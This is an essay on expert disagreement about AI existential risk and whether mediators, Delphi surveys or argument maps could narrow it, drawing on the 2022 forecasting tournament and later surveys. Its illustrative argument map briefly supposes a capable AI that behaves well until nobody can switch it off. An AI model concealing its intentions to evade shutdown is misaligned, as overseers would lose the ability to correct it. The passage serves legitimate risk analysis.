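# Can Language Model Mediators Narrow Expert Disagreement About AI Risk?

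## What experts disagree about when they disagree about AI risk

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. People in the field call an estimate of that probability a P(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published values that run from 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, through 46% for the safety researcher Paul Christiano, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, puts the figure at zero. It also describes two camps, one that regards AI as a tool people can control and another that regards it as an agent they cannot.

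One possible remedy is a mediator, a third party who helps people in a dispute but has no power to decide it. Mediators are usually people, but a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, could also do the job. It can read everything both sides have written and talk with each side for as long as they like. Whether this would help depends on what the experts disagree about, which we can't tell from a pair of percentages.

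### The 2022 tournament

The most careful measurement of the dispute comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts, mostly on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change. The others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the procedure in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

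Participants first wrote down their estimates in private. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters and revised their estimates. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants also wrote out their reasons at every stage, about five million words in all.

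The institute rewarded persuasion with cash prizes for the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most helpful. It also offered bonuses for accuracy on short-run questions due in 2024 and 2030. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward participants, so on the long-run questions they also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, and were scored on how close they came.

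Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the final medians for AI. "Extinction" here includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000, and "catastrophe" means more than 10% of humanity dying within five years.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
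| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

These medians come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, all volunteers, so they do not represent either profession. Still, the gap between the two groups is large enough to matter in practice. When Matt Clancy, who studies the economics of innovation, asked whether the returns to science are good on balance, his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

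The groups had started further apart. In the private first stage, the median AI expert put extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. Over four months of argument, the gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. The change looks smaller as a ratio, with the experts' figure going from twelve times the superforecasters' to eight times. Karger puts little weight even on this narrowing. News about AI during those months may have changed people's forecasts, and many experts dropped out. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

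Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in their peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that neither side materially changed the other's views. They attribute this to people looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, a habit that carries little risk of embarrassment when the answer is decades away.

### More recent estimates

Later surveys have not settled on a figure. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The gap suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those results with answers to nearly the same question from the audience at an event on AI risk at Harvard, whose median beforehand was about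 50%. People who attend such an event are not a random sample, and every expert survey has a milder version of that problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that changing the wording of a question can substantially change the results.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reported how 241 models from 33 developers answered the question the researchers were asked. The 10% figure is twice the researchers' median, so a model that mediates this dispute will probably start with a view of its own.

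On timelines, by contrast, experts and superforecasters now nearly agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April–May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the expert's median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

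The same panelists had rated AI's likely impact by 2040 nine months earlier, on a ten-point scale where electricity ranks as an 8. Over those nine months, the experts' rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. No mediator was involved, and the gap probably narrowed because both groups had watched the same AI progress. But agreement about timelines does not necessarily bring agreement about danger. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060, a modest difference compared with the eightfold gap in their estimates of extinction risk.

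### Where the disagreement comes from

Discussion can clear up confusion over definitions and fill gaps in what people know, but it does much less to resolve the other sources of disagreement about AI risk.

Experts use the same terms for AI risk but define them differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030, while the tournament's AI experts put the chance of catastrophe by that year at 0.35%. But the newer study counted a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic, while the tournament required the death of a tenth of humanity. Estimates also differ in their time frames and conditions. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects AI researchers' recent estimates of extinction risk: over 10%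 within a decade from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, about 50% with no stated date from Geoffrey Irving, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, on the condition that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Nobody can tell from these numbers how far the three men disagree, but a mediator could find out in an afternoon. That would not end the dispute, since the tournament's organizers spent about six months on definitions and the eightfold gap still appeared.

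Some of the dispute is about facts. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the question of whether the acceleration from AI automating AI research would transform the economy. Tournament participants disagreed on a similar question. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%. Discussion helps when one person knows something the other has missed, and Karger saw participants concede such points, but when nobody knows the answer, they have to wait for evidence.

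Unfamiliarity with AI safety may also explain part of the gap. Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many had little exposure to the field's core ideas, and that the least familiar were the least concerned. Teaching them these ideas might raise their risk estimates, but causation may instead run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature.

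People who agree on all the facts can still start from different assumptions about how the world works. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* says that sceptics tend to expect gradual change and a resilient world, while the concerned expect abrupt shifts, and that the two groups also differ over humanity's ability to coordinate. The tournament offers some support for this, since participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high ones for nuclear and biological risks. (Karger notes that they might expect AI to make those other risks worse.) Assumptions about pace also affect when people expect trouble. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two groups' forecasts for this century hardly converged, yet sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at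 30%, and concerned participants put it at 40%. Conversation can reveal such assumptions but seldom gives people a reason to drop them.

Experts also disagree about how far to trust long chains of argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of successive premises: that people can build powerful agentic AI by 2070 (65%), that they will have strong incentives to deploy it (80%), that making it safe will be much harder than making it attractive to deploy (40%), and that some systems will then seek power in seriously damaging ways (65%). The product is about 14%. A mediator can help readers examine a premise they dispute, but some readers may distrust any forecast that depends on so many steps, however plausible each one looks. Checking Carlsmith's premises one at a time would not answer that objection. Lohn (2026) reports in *Beyond P(doom) for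 AI Risk* that concerned forecasters gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments than sceptics did.

People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about what to do because their values differ. Two people who both put extinction at 3% might disagree about whether to halt AI development for the sake of future generations or continue it for the sake of patients who need new medicines now, and no fact about AI would settle their disagreement. Values can also affect the estimate itself, because someone has to decide whether a comfortable life under the direction of machines counts as "severe disempowerment". People who disagree about the probabilities can also share priorities. Tournament experts and superforecasters were far apart on the odds, but both gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the major risks.

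Loyalty to a group is the hardest source of disagreement to measure. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI risk as a priority. But worry about AI is a reason to attend, so these figures don't show that anyone believed something out of loyalty. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, wondered whether strong team identities had fed "tribal stubbornness". *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing factions, not just two. Debating in public in front of one's own side probably strengthens the effect of group loyalty, while private or anonymous exchange might weaken it.

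### Whether a single probability can express the dispute

Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, objects to the question that produces all these numbers. His example is a six-sided die. A player has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. If the question is how likely a star is, 1/3 is a fair answer, because one of the three known sides has a star. If the question is how strong the evidence for a star is, the answer is 1/6, because only one of the six sides certainly has one. If the question is whether a star could come up, the answer is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. Lohn calls the 1/6 "Belief" and the 4/6 "Plausibility", and the difference between them is ignorance. He thinks that ignorance dominates with AI, and that a single percentage conflates the three answers.

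Lohn would have each expert divide a total of 1 among certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). The probability of catastrophe is then C/(C + N). A sceptic at 0.1% could have C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, while a worried expert at 25% could have C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but they find the evidence for catastrophe equally strong. They disagree about the evidence for safety, which the sceptic finds fairly strong and the worried expert finds very weak. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility, and he thinks the real groups with those estimates did differ in C.

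He admits that his method has drawbacks. Experts would still have to put numbers on things they cannot know, and they have less practice with these numbers than with probabilities. The rules for combining their answers also give conflicting results. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain of safety, and another is 20% and 80% certain, one standard rule gives a joint Plausibility of catastrophe of about 4% and another gives 32%.

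The reply to Lohn is that the disagreement stays hidden without numbers. Karger argues that policy debates already rest on unstated forecasts, and that a reference set lets people say where they disagree with it. He recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI. When pressed for a figure, she said perhaps 15%, which the word "optimist" alone would not have revealed was five times the median of the tournament's AI experts.

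But these figures can depend heavily on what people see before they answer. When the institute surveyed members of the public, their median probability for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. After the same people saw a list of rare events with known probabilities, it fell to one in 30 million. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also find in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI comes from disagreement between them. The rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty. Lohn still wants policymakers to ask for probabilities, but he also wants them to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. That seems right, and a mediator could easily ask both questions too.

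### What a mediator could achieve

Suppose a mediator spends a month with the sceptics and the worried. Their estimates might converge. They might come to understand each other, so that each can explain the other's view in terms the other accepts, without anyone changing their estimate. They might agree on a text, such as a policy recommendation. Or their forecasts might become more accurate.

Convergence, agreement on a text and mutual understanding can each occur without the others. Karger suspects that people whose estimates of the risk differ tenfold would both endorse a legal liability regime for AI, which would be agreement on a text without convergence. People can also sign a text because it is vague. Mutual understanding can be partly measured by asking people to predict each other's answers. In the tournament, Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated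 other people's long-range forecasts of that risk.

Accuracy is the most important outcome and the hardest to observe. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) identify slow feedback as a basic obstacle in this domain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* now provides some feedback by scoring 38 of the tournament's questions. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. If the experts had deferred to the superforecasters on this question, the gap would have closed but the group would have been less accurate. The results also don't show which group to defer to on extinction, because the two were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and accuracy had no significant correlation with views on long-term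 risk.

Convergence alone does not prove success. Estimates can converge because one side got tired, because the doubters dropped out, or, as the survey of the public suggests, because everyone saw the same list of rare events. Disagreement can also improve accuracy. The median of the tournament's forecasts beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation, and that kind of gain depends on people making different mistakes.

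It may be better to ask a mediator to help find the crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main question. A crux that two opponents share is called a double crux. In 2022, the obvious candidates were forecasts of AI progress over the next few years, but when Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the least worried third, their short-run forecasts hardly differed. Nobody in the tournament had the job of looking further. Participants wrote in comment threads, with no third party to notice when two of them were stuck and ask why. One participant recalled wanting, throughout, to set up calls and examine the underlying assumptions.

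## Delphi: anonymous estimates revised over several rounds

In a Delphi study, each expert answers a questionnaire alone, sees an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and can then revise, usually over two to four rounds. Nobody has to back down in public, which ought to help in a dispute where people have reputations and allies to protect. The method usually brings estimates closer together, but how much it improves their accuracy is much less clear.

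The RAND Corporation, a think tank set up to advise the US Air Force, ran the first Delphi in 1951. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ran from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360, so the ratio of highest to lowest fell from 100 to about 2. Nobody knows whether the right number was in the final range. The report stayed secret for ten years. Dalkey and Helmer then published a journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), which gave the method's purpose as obtaining the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts.

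### The procedure

A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and each expert answers in private, often adding a written reason. The facilitator sends back the median and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, without naming anyone. The experts then answer again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the facilitator invites anyone outside the interquartile range to defend their answer or reconsider it. Experts near the middle can repeat their answers without having to defend them.

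The rounds end when the answers have mostly stopped changing. In *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, Belton, Wright and colleagues accept two stopping points: sufficient consensus, or a "stable dissensus" in which experts still disagree but no longer change their answers. The facilitator then takes the median or mean of the final answers as the group's answer, usually weighting experts equally.

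*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) gives a reason for each part of the design. Anonymity keeps the most talkative person from dominating, since how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Controlled feedback cuts out conversation that is more about people's interests than the problem. The group's answer is a statistic, so nobody has to agree with it. In Dalkey's experience, groups accept a Delphi result more readily than a consensus reached by direct discussion. That helps if the aim is agreement on a text, but a group can accept a wrong answer just as readily.

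### Why a shrinking spread proves little

Suppose five experts estimate the probability that someone will break a new AI model's safeguards within a day of its release. A later count of many releases shows that the right answer was 30%. After each round, every expert moves their estimate halfway towards the group's median.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2% | 6% | 8% |
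| Expert B | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| Expert C | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Expert D | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Expert E | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Highest minus lowest | 48 points | 24 points | 12 points |
| Error of the median | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |

The spread falls by three quarters, but the median is still 20 percentage points too low. The mean moves further from the correct figure, dropping from 19.6% to 12.4%. Expert D, whose first estimate was correct, ends up at half the correct figure.

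If the later count had been 10%, the same revisions in the table would have cut the average expert's error from 14.4 points to 3.6. The facilitator sees identical numbers in both cases and can't tell from the spread whether the estimates became more accurate.

According to what Delphi researchers call the theory of errors, the rounds help when the better informed keep their estimates and the less informed move towards them. Suppose Expert D has records of past releases, stays at 30% and explains why. Expert C reads the explanation and goes up to 25%, while the others revise as before. The second-round median is now 25%, and its error has dropped from 20 points to 5.

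### What makes people revise

In 1968, Dalkey's team gave 14 groups, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, about 350 almanac questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Between rounds, participants saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers. How much they changed their answers depended on how far they were from the median and also on how far they were from the true answer. Since nobody could see the true answer, the second effect suggests that people who knew more changed their answers less, as the theory of errors requires.

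Statistics show people where the group stands, while written reasons also give them arguments to judge. Gene Rowe and George Wright compared the two in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996). Their participants forecast economic and political events, then revised their forecasts after seeing statistics about the others' answers, the others' reasons, or no feedback. Accuracy rose in all three conditions, so some of Delphi's apparent benefit may come from thinking about a question twice. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy.

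Rowe, Wright and McColl found in a 2005 study that accuracy rose when participants received either statistics or reasons as feedback, but not when they received no feedback. However, majorities also pulled minorities towards them even when the majority was wrong, and giving reasons did not prevent this.

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, found much less movement. They gave 252 people, recruited online, ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, such as whether China and the US would resume trade talks. Each participant answered and then saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, always two to one against their own. Participants still changed at most a little over one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out, even though between 20% and 50% of the first answers were wrong on nine of the ten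 questions. Giving people three different arguments for each side, instead of one argument in several wordings, did not improve accuracy.

In 2011, some of this team had used forecasts of Australian rules football to study whether Delphi makes forecasts more accurate or only induces consensus. In the 2023 experiment, it did little to improve accuracy or produce consensus. A yes-or-no question may understate the group's influence, because an answer can't move partway from "no" to "yes", whereas an expert on AI risk can lower an estimate from 20% to 15%. The participants were also members of the public with little at stake. Experts who have defended an estimate in print might be even less willing to change it.

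Neither the 2005 study nor the 2023 one found that confident people changed their minds less, though the 2005 study found that people with better first forecasts did. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that panelists may take confidence as a sign of status when it is a poor guide to expertise. A facilitator who shares confidence ratings could therefore bring back some of the social pressure that anonymity was supposed to remove.

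Delphi needs a private first estimate to keep the first answers independent, but this also gives each expert a position to hold on to. Yaniv (2012) compared people who could form their own opinion before using other people's estimates with people who could not. The first group stuck to their initial opinions and made poorer use of the others' estimates, yet they were more confident.

### Whether the rounds add accuracy

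Combining a group's estimates adds some accuracy even before anyone revises. As Dalkey points out, the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the group. If the truth lies above the median, every estimate at or below the median is at least as far from the truth, and the same reasoning applies if the truth lies below. A fair test of Delphi therefore compares its final answer with a simple average of the first-round answers.

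Rowe and Wright collected such tests in a review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi beat the simple average in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, and they caution that laboratory versions differ from the original in the panel's expertise and the kind of feedback it gets.

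These tallies do not show how large the gains were, and Dalkey's experiments suggest they were modest. His groups' medians became more accurate more often than not, but accuracy improved less dramatically than the estimates converged. In one experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions. After feedback, their median answers got better on eight questions, got worse on four and stayed the same on eight. The same people then discussed the questions in groups of two or three. Afterward, their answers were better than their first ones on 11 questions and worse on nine, so the discussion had cut the net gain from four questions to two.

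Graefe, in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, had 227 people answer ten factual questions using one of those four methods, and found no significant overall difference in accuracy. RAND, which invented Delphi, also published a harsh critique of it, *Delphi Assessment* (1974), in which Sackman called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated and argued for replacing it with rigorous questionnaires. The later studies make that judgment look too severe for questions with checkable answers, but his objection still has force for questions such as extinction by 2100, where nobody can check the answer.

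Agreement can be evidence of accuracy if people reach it independently. Dalkey found that the average error in the first round rose with the spread of the answers, although the link was weak on any single question (a correlation of 0.26). Agreement is weaker evidence once the experts have seen each other's answers, so readers of a Delphi study need the spread from the first round as well as the last.

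### Versions that do not ask for agreement

Researchers at the University of Melbourne developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) while gathering forecasts for a US intelligence tournament. It keeps Delphi's private estimates and adds discussion. Experts first research a question alone and give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. They then see the group's anonymous estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, who encourages them to share evidence and sort out differences in how they read the question. Finally, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically without asking the group to agree.

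Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 people of varying expertise to eight groups and scored their estimates once the outcomes were known. The pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and the second round improved both individual and group judgments. Every group used the full protocol, so the study can't separate the effect of discussion from that of thinking again. Discussion did clear up ambiguous wording, which feedback consisting only of medians and quartiles can't do.

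Researchers disagree about how to combine the final estimates. Some would give more weight to experts who have done well on test questions. Opponents of this weighting, Hanea (2018) reports, think stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. The opponents have the better case so far on long-range AI risk, since the short-run scores from the 2022 tournament did not show whom to trust on extinction.

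The tournament resembled IDEA more than classical Delphi, since its participants argued with each other between estimates and did not have to agree. The eightfold gap in extinction estimates remained, so better discussion between private estimates is probably not enough to close it.

Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 to draw out the strongest opposing views on a policy question. The facilitator recruits people with rival positions and has them rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and each argument for importance and validity. In later rounds, participants explore why their ratings differ. Decision makers get the options with the best case for and against each one, rather than a group answer.

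Makkonen, Hujala and Uusivuori (2016), in *Policy experts' propensity to change their opinion along Delphi rounds*, consider it key to a successful Delphi that some panelists change their opinion after considering their peers' views. A policy Delphi, however, could succeed without anyone changing their mind if each side came away able to state the other's case. It would suit the parts of the AI dispute that are about values, because taking the median of the panel's answers cannot settle those.

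### A Delphi on AI risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method to survey 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They also rated, on five-point scales, who was vulnerable and who was responsible. Between rounds they saw histograms of the group's answers and one another's anonymous comments, with summaries written by a language model.

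Dropouts can create false convergence. If Expert E in the example above had left after the first round, the spread would have fallen from 48 points to 28 and the median from 10% to 8% without anyone changing their mind. Belton and colleagues note that when many people leave a Delphi, the dissenters are more likely to be among them. The British Psychological Society's *The Delphi method* recommends keeping a response rate of 70%. In the AI study, 214 experts (79%) completed all three rounds, which is good for a long survey, but the results could still be skewed if the 58 who left were unusually sceptical or unusually worried.

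A loose definition of consensus can have a similar effect. If answers are spread evenly across a five-point scale, 60% of them fall within one point of the median, so a rule that required only 60% would count even that spread as consensus. The AI study required 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and a majority to be on the median itself. (The main text sets that majority at over 60% and the supplement at over 50%.) This demanding rule was met by 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. Some of the agreement at the top may come from the scale, because nobody can answer higher than "extremely".

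The researchers did not apply this rule to the severity of harm, which is the subject of the dispute over catastrophe. They reported averages, such as a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, and the 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes only the uncertainty about their average estimate.

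Vague items are a more serious weakness. A million deaths counted as "catastrophic", but so did the permanent entrenchment of authoritarian rule, which the researchers concede may be closer in scale to 100 million deaths. Two experts could both answer 20% with entirely different events in mind. The researchers also asked about a world with "pragmatic mitigations" but deliberately kept the description short, so each expert had to imagine the policies. Written comments did expose one bad item, on the welfare of AI systems. Experts could not tell how to apply the harm scale to it, and the researchers left those ratings out of their main figures.

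The choice of panel probably matters most. Experts needed two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to AI governance and risk, and some put themselves forward through a public form. People who think the whole field is misguided are unlikely to have made three substantive contributions to it. Experts also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the estimates for AI pursuing its own goals came from people who work on that problem. The researchers acknowledge that both features may have raised the estimates. A panel like this can rank risks for people who already take them seriously, but it can't show whether sceptics would have changed their minds or persuaded others.

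The main text gives the final ratings but not how far they moved between rounds, so it offers no measure of convergence. The survey also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers to save them effort. This made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged, so an unchanged rating could reflect either conviction or fatigue.

The researchers judge that disagreements about who is vulnerable are mostly factual and that disagreements about who is responsible are mostly about values. They suggest adversarial collaboration for those that Delphi could not resolve. A histogram can show an expert that a colleague puts the risk five times higher. The belief that explains the difference may be in the comments, but the experts received those as a list that didn't link objections to the claims they addressed.

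## Argument maps: drawing out claims and the links between them

An argument map places each objection next to the claim it attacks, so two experts can point to the box where they disagree. Practice in mapping seems to improve people's reasoning. There is much less evidence that it brings opponents closer to agreement, and the most ambitious map of the AI-risk debate stalled before outside experts had added their estimates.

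### One argument in three kinds of map

One short argument for worrying about AI goes like this. People will build AI systems that plan better than humans do, and let those systems pursue long-term goals with little supervision. Some of the systems will have goals that nobody intended, and people will not correct them in time. So AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

A tree of reasons has the conclusion at the top and the reasons and objections beneath it. Twardy explains in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (2004) that a reason often consists of several claims that only work together. His students' most common mistake was to draw such claims as separate reasons. The four claims above form a single reason, because the argument fails if any one of them is false. Drawing four separate arrows would wrongly suggest that three good reasons remain if one claim is false.

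Twardy also taught a rule for finding hidden premises: every meaningful term in the conclusion must appear somewhere in each reason. "Existential catastrophe" is in the conclusion above but in none of the four claims. The missing premise is that a failure to correct the systems would end in catastrophe and not in damage that people could repair. With that premise added, along with an objection and a reply, the tree looks like this:

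- AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century, because (all five together):
  - People build AI systems that plan better than they do.
  - They let these systems pursue long-term goals with little supervision.
  - Some of the systems have goals that nobody intended.
  - People do not correct those systems in time.
    - However, companies will switch off a system that misbehaves.
      - However, a capable system may behave well until nobody can switch it off.
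  - The failure leads to an existential catastrophe.

Someone who expects the world to be resilient would probably object to the last premise, which the original argument never stated.

An issue-based map starts from an open question, lists rival positions on it and attaches arguments to each position. Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed the format in 1970 for planning problems. Here the question could be what governments should do about highly capable AI, with "halt development" and "require safety tests before release" as two of the positions. The argument above would support a halt. An argument against a halt is that it would delay new medicines. That argument has no place in the tree because it doesn't bear on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. So an issue-based map can include disputes about values, but it doesn't show which position is best.

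Neither map records how strongly anyone believes the claims in it, so two experts could approve every box in the tree and still disagree widely about the conclusion. A probabilistic model gives each claim a number. In a chain like this one, each number is a conditional probability, the chance that a step happens if all the earlier ones have happened. The product of the five is the probability of catastrophe by this route. The figures below are invented.

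| Step | Worried expert | Sceptic | Worried expert, product so far | Sceptic, product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People build AI that plans better than they do | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| They let it pursue long-term goals with little supervision | 80% | 60% | 72% | 48% |
| Some systems have goals nobody intended | 60% | 40% | 43% | 19% |
| People do not correct them in time | 60% | 40% | 26% | 7.7% |
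| The failure leads to existential catastrophe | 50% | 30% | 13% | 2.3% |

The two experts never differ by more than 20 percentage points on any step, but the worried expert's final estimate is 5.6 times the sceptic's, not far short of the eightfold gap in the 2022 tournament. A mediator would find no single decisive disagreement here. Even if the sceptic adopted the worried expert's figure for the last step, where the ratio between their answers is largest, the sceptic's estimate would rise only from 2.3% to 3.8%.

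Much of the real dispute seems to have this form. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the chains of premises behind optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about AI and finds that disputes over existential risk center on premises about causes and forecasts.

The multiplication can mislead, however. Splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the product. Ten steps at 90% each, for example, give only 35%. The chain also covers only one route to catastrophe, and a map that leaves out a route on which opponents agree will make them look further apart than they are. Suppose both experts put 5% on an independent second route, such as a gradual loss of control with no single point of failure. Their totals become 17% and 7%, and the ratio between them falls from 5.6 to 2.4.

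It is also unclear whether people estimate the steps better than the whole. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes a model of AI-assisted cyberattacks that multiplies how often attacks start, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. A commenter guessed that cybersecurity experts would do better if asked directly for the annual damage. Krys, replying for the project, said that experts in its workshops had preferred narrower questions. He treated the reliability of the final figure calculated from those answers as a separate issue.

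### Gains in reasoning

Most studies of argument mapping measure students' critical thinking. Tim van Gelder, who developed a mapping course and its software at the University of Melbourne, pooled 26 studies for a 2015 chapter, *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*. Students in these studies took a test before and after a one-semester course. They gained about 0.7 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above roughly three quarters of the original class. In the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity, the gain was 0.85. For comparison, he cites gains of about 0.11 from a semester at university and 0.34 from critical-thinking teaching in general.

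Some of this gain could be due to the enthusiasm of van Gelder, who invented the method. Twardy, who had been a sceptic at a rival university, took over van Gelder's course to test this. He was a novice teacher and thought he had taught the first half badly, but his students still gained 0.72 standard deviations, compared with about 0.8 under van Gelder.

Neither man's figures come from a randomized trial, and van Gelder wrote in 2015 that nobody had ever run a large one. The lack of randomization may not distort the results much. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) summarizes a meta-analysis of all kinds of critical-thinking teaching, where the average effect was 0.39 in simple before-and-after studies and 0.30 in randomized experiments.

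The choice of test may matter more. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* that most mapping studies relied on one critical-thinking test with poor reliability. When other researchers gave students both that test and logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, the effects on the LSAT questions were only a third as large.

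Cullen's team therefore used the LSAT questions themselves. At Princeton, 105 students took a 12-week seminar in which they diagrammed arguments from philosophy papers, and 56 others formed a comparison group. The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the start, while the comparison group answered 0.5 more. After adjustment for starting scores, the seminar's advantage fell from about 2.1 questions to 1.5. The researchers could not assign students at random, and they concede that they can't separate the effect of the diagrams from that of intensive teaching with weekly feedback. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies, still describes robust evidence as scarce.

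The gains also took a lot of practice, with the Princeton students spending about five and a half hours a week on exercises. Van Gelder (2006), in *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, complains that outsiders who tested his method usually dropped the heavy practice and then failed to find the gains. AI researchers in a dispute are unlikely to do a semester of exercises, so someone else would probably have to draw the map for them. These courses don't show how much people gain from a map drawn by someone else.

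Better reasoning also wouldn't necessarily lead to agreement, because someone who learns to find the hidden premise in an opponent's argument may just become better at attacking that argument.

### Whether maps reduce disagreement

Mark Klein of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the Deliberatorium, a website where users post questions, ideas and arguments into a shared issue-based map. Each point is supposed to appear only once, and moderators check that users have put it in the right place. In a trial at the University of Naples, about 220 students spent three weeks discussing the use of biofuels in Italy and posted more than 3,000 items. The trial was good evidence that a large group can build a map together, but not that its members' opinions moved closer.

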